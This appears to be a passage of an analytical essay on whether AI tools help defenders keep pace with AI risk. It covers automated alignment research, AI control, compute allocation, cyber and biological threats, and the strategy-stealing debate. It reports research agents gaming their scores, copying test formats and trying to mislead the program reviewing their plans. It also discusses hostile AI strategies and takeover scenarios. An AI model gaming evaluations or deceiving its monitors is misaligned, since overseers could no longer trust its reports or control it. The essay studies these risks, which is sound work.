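Suppose a system of capability $C$ requires $3C$ units of defensive work, such as testing how the system behaves and monitoring what it does. If AI tools built with the same technology supply $\beta C$ units, people have to supply the other $(3 - \beta)C$.

| Contribution of AI tools ($\beta$) | Human work at capability 10 | Human work at capability 100 |
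|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Without tools, a tenfold rise in capability takes ten times as much human work, but once $\beta$ reaches 3, it takes no additional human work. The required defense still rises from 30 to 300 units in every row, and the developer still has to pay for the computing power that the tools use.

Mistakes about $\beta$ matter most when the tools do nearly all the work. A developer that believes $\beta$ is 2.9 when it is really 2.6 needs four times as many people as it planned.

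Treating $\beta$ as constant also assumes that the tools improve as fast as the danger grows. If they supplied $10\sqrt{C}$ units of work instead, they would cover all the work up to a capability of about 11 but only a third of it at 100. Success with today's systems would then be weak evidence about later ones. A cautious developer might also check each new model only with an older one it has more reason to trust. If the new model is twice as capable as the older one, the tools supply $\beta C/2$, so $\beta$ has to reach 6 before people can stop contributing.

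The case for relying on AI tools anyway is that people may be too slow. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith worries that large amounts of fast AI labor could speed up capability research while safety work still depends on a few human researchers. Anthropic noted in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that its models already help develop their successors, and asked whether they could speed up alignment research in the same way.

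### An experiment with automated safety researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), published by Anthropic in August 2026, tested how well AI agents do this work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how far the retraining closed the gap between the original model's performance and perfect performance on three to five public tests. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model.

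For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had not been working toward. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

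Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates how good the winning method is. The check on side effects was also weak. A method failed only if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions, and a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

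A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. In 26 cases the agent trained the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it wrote training data that copied the format of a test, and in 8 it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

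In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72 percent. The early version's score is impressive for 2,400 training examples, but that model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on this type of audit.

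The experiment is good evidence that $\beta$ is well above zero for faults that researchers can measure, but it doesn't show that $\beta$ will stay constant. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when a system works on its own for days, which would make each attempted fix take much longer to evaluate. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capability.

### Errors that nobody catches

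The agents could improve so quickly because every fault had a test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research has no comparable tests. Developers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed, so training an AI to satisfy human judges will reproduce the flaws.

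Human review can fail even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. When people train a system on their approval, it learns to avoid the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers aren't used to looking for.

It is also difficult to combine evidence from several tests. Suppose a developer runs five different tests, each with a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all five rest on the same false assumption and fail together. The chance that all five miss the flaw rises to about 5 percent, more than 150 times higher, although each test's own chance of missing it rises only from 20 to 24 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more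 of these hidden connections, because copies of one model share the same training.

Chen and colleagues' experiment has a connection of this kind, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating. The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4 percent if the researcher and the monitor have the same blind spots. Adding more agents might not solve the problem. In another study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

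Carlsmith is more hopeful. He separates research that experiments or formal proofs can check from conceptual research, whose main test is whether people find it convincing after thinking about it. He expects AI to automate the first kind fairly safely, and then to help researchers build better ways to evaluate the second. This order seems sensible, but the second step depends on the judgments that Bowkis and colleagues distrust.

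For a developer, a tool with undetected errors is worse than one that obviously fails. In the example, a developer that believes $\beta$ is 3 will assign no people to the work. If a third of what the tools produce is wrong, $\beta$ is really 2, and the defense falls short by a third without anyone knowing.

### The leading developer's advantage

Shared technology more clearly helps the defender when the attacker is an outsider with a weaker model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of cheaper computing and better training methods. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that anyone who still spends $1,000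 can train a better model than before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

Developers with the strongest models can use their lead for defense, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. Even when better training no longer improves a model much, a company with more computing power can run more copies of it, or run them faster.

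The defender's lead can still shrink. Suppose the defender's tools have a performance of 90 and the attacker's 10, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its performance. The attacker then succeeds 10 percent of the time, and this doesn't change if both performances double. But if 90 is the highest performance the task allows, only the attacker can improve, and its chance of success rises toward 50 percent as it catches up.

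Pilz and colleagues also warn that in some fields a better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one. For instance, they doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with the help of a somewhat weaker model. The developer also loses its advantage in any capability if it publishes the model's parameters or fails to prevent their theft.

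If a system is misaligned, the most capable model may itself be the attacker. The leading company then has no stronger model to check it with and must rely on weaker models, human reviewers, or copies of the suspect model. Oversight generally gets less reliable as the capability gap between a system and its overseer widens, though how quickly depends on the task.

### One pool of computing power

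In an arms race between countries, the attacker's spending doesn't come out of the defender's budget. Inside an AI company it can. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and other uses. His model follows a company through a "takeoff period," which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. The company splits its computing power among capability research ($x$), safety research ($s$) and customers ($i$):

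$$x + s + i = 1$$

The starting shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. The danger of losing control grows with capability, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces this danger at every later stage. In the model's calibration, one year of safety research at the starting share cuts later danger by about 64 percent. Half of that learning would happen without any dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

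Extra computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay progress, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which choice hurts customers less depends largely on how much of the computing power they would get once capability research ends. With Gan's starting numbers, taking it from customers hurts them less if their share would exceed 63.5 percent. But he notes that in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, taking it from capability research hurts customers less.

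Gan finds that most of the extra safety research should come early, because knowledge protects against all later danger. If customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The starting risks are judgments about a scenario, not measurements, so the size of the reduction is more informative than the level of risk.

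Competition reduces the gain. In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive and when a rule makes them do more of it. If every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, safety knowledge builds up about 1.6 times as fast, but capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. Risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If capability research had stayed at 50 percent, the same formulas would give a risk of about 46 percent, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

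In this version of the model, labs get no value from serving customers during the takeoff period, so they can easily take computing power away from customers. Real companies need the revenue and would probably speed up less. The calibration also holds the productivity of safety research constant as models improve, which leaves out the effect that $\beta$ describes. Gan's equations allow that productivity to rise, but nobody has good data on how fast.

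Some people argue that slowing capability research would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, though they oppose the race it supports. On this view, researchers need powerful systems to study, since results from weak ones may not apply to them, and powerful systems can do some of the research themselves. If this is right, spending on capability also contributes to defense.

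A new system strengthens defense only if the developer uses it for defense. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superhuman AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company broke this commitment, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024. A company can own tools that would give it a high $\beta$ and still use most of them to build the next model.

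### Whether there is an attacker at all

Alignment research tries to produce AI systems without harmful aims, whereas a missile defense planner has no comparable way to make the missiles friendly.

To compare prevention with defense, let $p$ be the probability that a system has harmful aims, and let $A/(A+D)$ be its chance of success if it does. Harm requires both. If the developer will accept a probability of harm no greater than $h$, then

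$$p \cdot \frac{A}{A+D} \le h \quad \Rightarrow \quad D^* = A\left(\frac{p}{h} - 1\right)$$

The table sets $h$ at 0.1 percent.

| Probability of harmful aims ($p$) | Attack success the developer can allow | Required defense |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | $999A$ |
| 10% | 1% | $99A$ |
| 1% | 10% | $9A$ |
| 0.2% | 50% | $A$ |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Reducing $p$ from 10 percent to 1 percent cuts the required defense elevenfold, from $99A$ to $9A$. Reducing it again to 0.1 percent saves only the remaining $9A$, because prevention alone then meets the standard. A developer should therefore compare the cost of lowering $p$ with the cost of the defense it would replace.

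For a fixed $p$, the required defense still grows in proportion to $A$. It grows faster than $A$ if more capable systems are also more likely to have harmful aims, as Gan's model assumes. If $p$ is 1 percent when $A$ is 10 and 10 percent when $A$ is 100, the required defense rises from 90 to 9,900, a 110-fold increase for a tenfold increase in capability.

The value of $p$ also means something different for AI than for people. If 1 percent of a company's employees are dishonest, a few employees will steal, and the others can help catch them. Copies of one AI model share their training, so a 1 percent chance of harmful aims may mean a 1 percent chance that every copy has them. $A$ should then cover all the copies that could act together, not just one.

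Some proposals for demonstrating that a system is safe already separate these quantities. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. In the formula, inability corresponds to a very small $A$, control to a large $D$ and trustworthiness to a low $p$. Relying on AI advisers brings back the question of whether the developer can trust its tools.

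### Planning for hostility and preventing it

Some researchers think the developer can't know $p$ well enough to rely on it and should plan its defense as if the system were hostile. Research on *AI control* does this by testing safety measures against a model assumed to be trying to defeat them.

The best argument for this view is that a harmful system may pass the same tests as a harmless one. Suppose a developer initially estimates $p$ at 10 percent, and the system then passes an audit that every harmless system would pass. If only 1 percent of harmful systems would pass, $p$ falls to 0.11 percent, and the required defense drops from $99A$ to about $0.1A$. If half of them would pass, $p$ is still 5.3 percent and the requirement is $52A$. If 90 percent would pass, the audit lowers the requirement only to $90A$.

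Experience so far favors caution. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe, and it couldn't identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for the behavior it missed, but says finding the most worrying behavior before release is still difficult.

Planning for a hostile system means setting $p$ at 100 percent, which requires a large defense, $999A$ in the example. Developers can reduce this requirement by restricting what the system can reach, since a tenth of the $A$ needs only a tenth of the defense. The restrictions also make the system less useful, so they become harder to keep as more capable systems take on more valuable work.

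Others think contest models don't apply to prevention. An attacker studies the defense and changes its plans, whereas a developer trying to give a system good aims faces a technical question that has an answer, however hard it is to find. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes the difficulty of the problem as set by nature. For example, developers can't change which training methods lead a system to scheme. A method that worked might also protect every copy of a system at once, and the developer wouldn't have to add more of it each time the system gained computing power.

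Anthropic's assessment also provides some support for this. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had become less common across its released models and suspects that changes in training caused the decline, which suggests that developers can influence how a system behaves as well as guard against it.

But prevention can still face something like an opponent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval favors errors that reviewers fail to notice. Although no one intends it, this training exploits gaps in the reviewers' judgment much as an attacker would. More training can make the problem worse, just as a larger attacking force can take more advantage of a gap in defenses.

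Carlsmith also thinks we feel safe around other people largely because society limits what any one person can do, not because people routinely refuse power they could easily take. Even a system with aims as good as most people's might therefore need limits, which complicates the hope for prevention.

The formula suggests that the two approaches are less opposed than they sound. A developer has to set $p$ no lower than its evidence allows and build the defense that this value requires, rather than assume that the system is either hostile or safe. The disagreement is about how low a value of $p$ the evidence can justify. If audits can justify 1 percent but not 0.1 percent, prevention has removed most of the need for defense, but the developer still needs a defense nine times as strong as the system.

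### The safety range and the capability frontier

Carlsmith's framework includes both prevention and defense. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed. Its *safety range* is the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Research on controlling a system's motives extends the range, as do restrictions on what the system can do and efforts to make the rest of the world harder to attack.

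The safety range is the required-defense curve read in the other direction: it gives the greatest capability that the available defense can handle. In the first example, if a system requires $3C$ units of defense and people can supply 300, the range is

$$C_{\text{safe}} = \frac{300}{3 - \beta}$$

Without AI tools, the range ends at a capability of 100. It reaches 150 with $\beta = 1$, 300 with $\beta = 2$, and 3,000 with $\beta = 2.9$. Prevention has a similar effect in the second example. With 300 units of defense and a tolerated risk of 0.1 percent, the range is about 33 if $p$ is 1 percent, 75 if it is 0.5 percent, and 300 if it is 0.2 percent. In both examples, the range grows faster as progress nears the point where no further human work or defense is needed.

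Developers also have to know where their range ends. Carlsmith calls this *risk evaluation*, and distinguishes it from safety progress, which extends the range, and *capability restraint*, which is the ability to wait until it is safe to proceed. In the example with AI tools, a developer that believes $\beta$ is 2 when it is 1 thinks its range extends to 300, although it ends at 150. If it then builds a system with a capability of 200, it will wrongly believe that the system is well within its range.

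Carlsmith calls this a toy model. It treats capability as a single quantity, but a system may be inside the safe range for writing software and outside it for biology. Each developer also has its own safe range and frontier, so a careful company can stay well within its range while a rival goes past its own. The fear of falling behind gives both a reason to take more risk.

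## Delay, uneven defenders and failures that cannot be undone

A developer that has gone past its safety range needs time to extend it, and most contest models leave time out. In the zero-day model, the defender wins once it has found every flaw, but the model doesn't cover how long the attacker has the advantage before then or who is harmed.

### How long the attacker's advantage lasts

In the model with 10 flaws, if both sides invest the same amount $x$, the attacker can expect $x(10-x)/10$ zero days. That is more than one whenever

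$$x(10 - x) > 10$$

This holds while $x$ is between 1.13 and 8.87. The upper limit is about eight times the lower one, so the dangerous window lasts about three doublings of investment. If investment doubles every four months, the window lasts about a year.

The defender may also be ahead or behind. The window is the period in which the attacker can expect more than one zero day. Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't calculate its length, so the figures in the table are new calculations from their formula.

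| Defender's position | Most zero days the attacker can expect | Length of the window | Length if investment doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doublings ahead | 0.6 | None | None |
| One doubling ahead | 1.25 | 1.4 doublings | 6 months |
| Level | 2.5 | 3.0 doublings | 12 months |
| One doubling behind | 5 | 4.1 doublings | 16 months |
| Two doublings behind | 7.5 | 5.1 doublings | 21 months |

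A defender that is one doubling behind has found only half of the flaws when the attacker finds the last one, so the peak rises from 2.5 to 5 zero days. Compared with a defender that keeps pace, the window opens at about the same time but closes later, and the attacker gets almost 90 percent more zero days over the whole transition.

The windows' lengths in months depend entirely on how fast investment grows. If investment doubled once a year, the window would last three years even for a defender that kept up with the attacker. Slowing both sides equally therefore delays the window but makes it longer. Slowing only the attacker is much more useful, because a defender that stays two doublings ahead never faces a window.

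One way to slow attackers is to restrict access to the strongest AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a formal model to compare controlled access with an open-weight release. In the simplest version, harm rises with adversaries' capability and falls with defenders' capability. Under certain conditions, controlled access is better unless adversaries would get the capability anyway faster than a single threshold speed. Above that threshold, release is better, presumably because restrictions would then mostly hold back defenders.

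The threshold can disappear, so that the same choice is better however quickly or slowly adversaries catch up. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and a large enough penalty for this irreversibility makes controlled access better even when adversaries catch up quickly. Large benefits from wide access can favor release even when adversaries are slow.

The simplest version probably understates the value of a head start. It adds the harm from attackers and subtracts the protection from defenders separately, so an early repair doesn't make a later attack any less useful. In the zero-day model, an early repair does make later attacks less useful, so a defender with a long enough lead can skip the dangerous window.

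### When one failure is too many

The table assumes that the defender can live with one zero day, but the operator of a nuclear plant might not be able to. The cost of a stricter standard is clearest in the version of the model with diminishing returns. Against an attacker that finds everything, a defender that wants to leave only $s$ of $N$ flaws on average needs

$$D^* = N \ln\left(\frac{N}{s}\right)$$

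With 10 flaws at the start, a defender needs about 23 units of effort to reduce the average number remaining to one (22 when counting searches one at a time). Reducing the average to 0.01, which means roughly a 1 percent chance that a flaw remains, takes 69 units. Each tenfold reduction takes another 23 units, so a standard a hundred times as strict takes three times the effort. If both sides double their effort every four months, the defender reaches the stricter standard a little over six months after the looser one.

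This improves safety with fairly little extra investment. Under the ratio form, an equally large cut in the tolerated attack success rate, from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, multiplies the required defense by 111. A society that can't accept even one failure should therefore worry most about contests that have no finite set of weaknesses to close.

Failures that can't be undone also prevent learning. A defender that survives its mistakes can spend too little, suffer an attack, and then spend more. Many organizations manage their computer security this way.

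### Organizations that lag in defense

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, from August 2025, describes "trailing-edge organizations" that rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates slowly. In a UK government survey that the paper cites, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

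This neglect could be a reasonable bet when attacks needed skilled people, because there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, and most companies escaped notice. AI weakens that protection by making attacks cheaper, letting less skilled people attempt them, and making attackers harder for the police to trace. As a result, companies that were never worth attacking can become targets even if they have changed nothing.

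The 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit reporting agency, shows how slowly a large company can respond. On March 6, the maintainers of a program it used announced a serious flaw and a fix. Equifax's staff patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it 68 days after the announcement and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice until the end of July. An audit years earlier had found eight weaknesses in how the company installed updates, and many still hadn't been fixed.

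An attacker that can turn a published fix into a working attack in two days would not give a company 68 days to find its mistake. Equifax had spent two years on its repair plan. At one doubling every four months, a two-year lag is six doublings. In the ten-flaw model, an attacker six doublings ahead would have 9.8 of the ten flaws to itself at its peak.

Companies also don't bear all the damage from a breach. Suppose a breach would cost a company $1 million and its customers $4 million, and that spending $100,000 a year on security would cut the chance of a breach from 10 to 5 percent. The company would save only $50,000 a year on average, so it wouldn't spend the money, even though it and its customers together would save $250,000. If AI raises the chance of a breach to 30 percent and the same spending would halve it, the company's own saving rises to $150,000 and it has a reason to pay.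 But by then many other companies will be competing for the same security staff, who are already scarce.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 had the same mismatch on a larger scale. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, while the attackers collected about $250,000 in ransom. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends letting people sue companies that lose their data through unreasonably poor security, and subsidizing security audits for small firms.

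Both attacks happened before AI could help much, so they are better evidence that organizations are slow than that AI will multiply attacks. The paper is also fairly optimistic about the long run. It predicts that automated code review will reduce flaws per line of new code and that defenders will gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their own networks. But every company's network is different, so each company has to adapt these tools to its own systems.

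*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes possible "flash attacks" that would compromise a system within minutes, before anyone could respond. A company can't stop such an attack by spending more afterwards, so its defenses must already be running and able to act without waiting for a person.

### Biological threats

A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, so the harm can grow without more effort from the attacker. In the simplest models of an epidemic, each infected person infects $R$ others on average. If $R$ is 3, a single case has about a two in three chance of starting a growing outbreak, and five separate cases have a more than 99 percent chance. One release may therefore be enough, and further releases add little.

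To stop the growth, defenders have to cut transmission by at least $1 - 1/R$, which is 67 percent for $R = 3$ and 80 percent for $R = 5$. The required cut is the same after one release or a hundred, just as the defense needed for a fully defended border doesn't depend on the number of attacks. The required cut rises if AI helps an attacker make a pathogen that spreads more easily.

Defenders also have to meet the requirement quickly. If cases double every week, they multiply about a thousandfold in ten weeks. Regulators authorized the first widely used Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was unusually fast. New vaccines can reduce the eventual toll, but in the first months defenders have to rely on what is already in place.

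Bengio and colleagues list several measures that could be ready in advance. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, health agencies can extend disease surveillance to detect new threats, building owners can reduce the spread of disease indoors, and researchers can develop antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Most of these measures don't depend on knowing which pathogen an attacker will use, which is encouraging, but the list doesn't include how long they would take to put in place.

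The size of the threat is also uncertain. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Controlled studies suggest that AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone, but Bengio and colleagues say larger studies are needed. Most tests examine one tool at a time, but a real project might combine several, so it is unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the risk. Many safeguards on biological AI tools have had little testing.

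Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that defenders could move fast enough. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to a well-known scenario in which a superhuman AI transforms the economy within a few years. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fill buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

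This is a good objection to any story in which attackers benefit from enormous growth and defenders don't, but it is weaker if attack and defense face different obstacles. An AI can seize land without permission, but installing air filters requires the consent of millions of building owners and someone to pay for the work. The second-strongest AI also has to be on the defenders' side, and the defenders have to start before the release.

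### Whether well-behaved AI could protect everyone else

Buterin's reply assumes that friendly AI can offset hostile AI. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts this. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that even powerful, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) would often fail to protect the world from out-of-control ones.

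Byrnes gives several reasons a good AGI might fail to stop an out-of-control one. Attack may be easier than defense. People may not trust the good AGI enough to let it act, and it may lack the resources to act effectively. Some dangers may be impossible to defend against once an out-of-control AGI exists, so the only defense is to prevent anyone from building it. He doesn't expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems.

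That leaves him with three extreme options. Someone could forcibly stop everyone from building AGI, people could rely on friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction, or the world could build an enormous defense system after a catastrophe. He thinks none of them is likely, because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI so aggressively and an imperfect attempt could itself be disastrous.

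*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, 2025, written partly with AI) argues that a defensive AI can do only what the law permits, because it acts for a person or organization that has to obey it. An AI working for a security company may have few legal options outside its clients' own computers. One working for the police can act only after a crime and only within one country, and one working for an army can act abroad but risks starting a war. A hostile AI can ignore these limits, so it can break into computers, steal money and use the money to hire people.

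These limits don't shrink as the defensive AI becomes more capable, so attackers and defenders with equally capable AI can get different results. Governments can change the limits by changing the law, though. Barten and Martin also acknowledge that lawful defenders have advantages, such as open access to money and staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

Barten and Martin also warn that victory in a single domain might be enough for a takeover. More layers of defense within a domain help the defender, but having more domains to defend raises the total risk. If a defender has a 95 percent chance of holding each of five domains, it has only a 77 percent chance of holding them all. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, it needs about a 99.8 percent chance of holding each one. Barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.

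### The strategy-stealing assumption

The main opposing argument is an older one, from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines a world in which AI systems with goals unlike ours control 1 percent of all resources and people control the other 99 percent. If people divided into 99 equal groups and each could do whatever the hostile systems do, each group should end up with as much influence as those systems, so people would keep about 99 percent of the influence over the future.

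The assumption is that for any strategy the hostile AI could use, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. For example, a hostile AI might make money by starting companies, and a friendly AI could start the same companies and put the profits in its owners' accounts. People don't need to know their long-term goals yet, as long as they gain influence they can use later. In contest models, this is the Tullock function with investments of 1 and 99, which gives the attacker a 1 percent share.

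Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important in his view is that people may be unable to build capable AI that shares their aims, in which case they have nothing to copy the strategy with. Several of the others concern what people need and what they are willing to risk:

- People are fragile. A hostile AI that needs no food or clean air could threaten to release an engineered plague, and a friendly AI couldn't make the same threat in return.
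- People are easier to manipulate than a fixed goal. An AI that follows someone's wishes can be led astray by anyone who changes those wishes.
- A minority could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and a majority that cares about the world can't copy that strategy.
- People spend much of their wealth on living. If they put only a tenth of it toward the future while the AI puts in everything, a 1 percent share could become about 10 percent.

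He still considers the assumption accurate enough to plan with, and treats the failures as separate problems to solve. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing harm.

Wei Dai objects in the comments that "assumption" is the wrong word. He thinks it is a goal people would have to work to achieve, and that other goals might be better if it turned out to be too hard. He also sees a conflict between safety and competitiveness, because a friendly AI that respects its users' wishes will also respect their mistakes, and so will do worse than a hostile AI that plans without such limits. For example, users might reject a strategy because it is too complicated to understand, which would prevent them from stealing the most effective ones.

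Christiano replied that a friendly AI would follow what users would want on reflection rather than their narrow instructions. For example, users might want to gain wealth while keeping control of it. This helps only if the AI can work out those wishes correctly, and doing so is part of the alignment problem he set aside.

Much of the difference between Christiano and Byrnes depends on what the contest is about. If 1 percent is a share of influence, people who keep 99 percent have done very well. If it is the annual chance of an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of one within 50 years is about 40 percent. Christiano's plague example is of the second kind, so his own list includes the case that worries Byrnes.

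They also differ on whether the majority would act in time. The majority can stop a dangerous minority only if it notices the danger, agrees on what to do and lets its AI systems do it. Byrnes especially doubts that it would let them. The strategy-stealing assumption is more convincing for gradual competition over money and territory than for a sudden attack. It is also more convincing while developers with good intentions have the strongest models.

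### Why an even balance may be worst for states

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that a shift in the balance toward attack does not always leave states worse off. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The loser of a war disappears, and the winner takes its territory and no longer needs an army.

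When defense is strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace costs little. As attack gets easier, each state has to spend more to deter the other, and eventually deterrence fails and they fight. Past that point, making attack even easier improves the result, for two reasons. Extra arms matter most when attack and defense are evenly balanced, so states spend the most on wars near that balance. Wars also end sooner when attack is easy.

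Bressler and colleagues treat a war as a series of operations. Each operation either ends the war or results in a stalemate, which leads to another operation. The chance of a stalemate is $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ measures the attacker's advantage and equals 1 when the balance is even.

| Balance | Chance that an operation ends in stalemate | Average number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Defense favored ten to one | 91% | 11 |
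| Even | 50% | 2 |
| Attack favored ten to one | 9% | 1.1 |

The war in the first row would be the longest, but neither state in the model has a reason to start it. The worst results come in the middle, where deterrence costs the most and wars are large and long. Bressler and colleagues cite Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until Toyotomi Hideyoshi and others learned to take castles quickly with siege cannons. The country was then unified and at peace for over 250 years.

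The second version of the paper, from October 2024, had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and Bressler and colleagues urge caution about the result. Leaders have often overestimated how easy an attack would be, as when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 expecting a quick victory. The result also holds only if winning is worth the losses from the war, which would not be true of a war with nuclear or biological weapons. And it counts the peace the winner later enjoys as a benefit, but that peace would do little good for anyone else if the winner were a misaligned system.

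The ranking still suggests a problem for defenders that expect growth to help them eventually. In the ten-flaw example, the attacker must match the defender's investment to expect one zero day when the defender invests 1.13 and again when it invests 8.87. By this measure, growth brings the two sides to an even balance twice, as the window opens and as it closes. If states compete in a similar way, the second crossing could bring heavy spending and long conflicts just as defense is about to gain the advantage. This is a possibility to check rather than a prediction, because software security differs from war between states. A hacker doesn't take over the company it attacks and so end its own need for defense.
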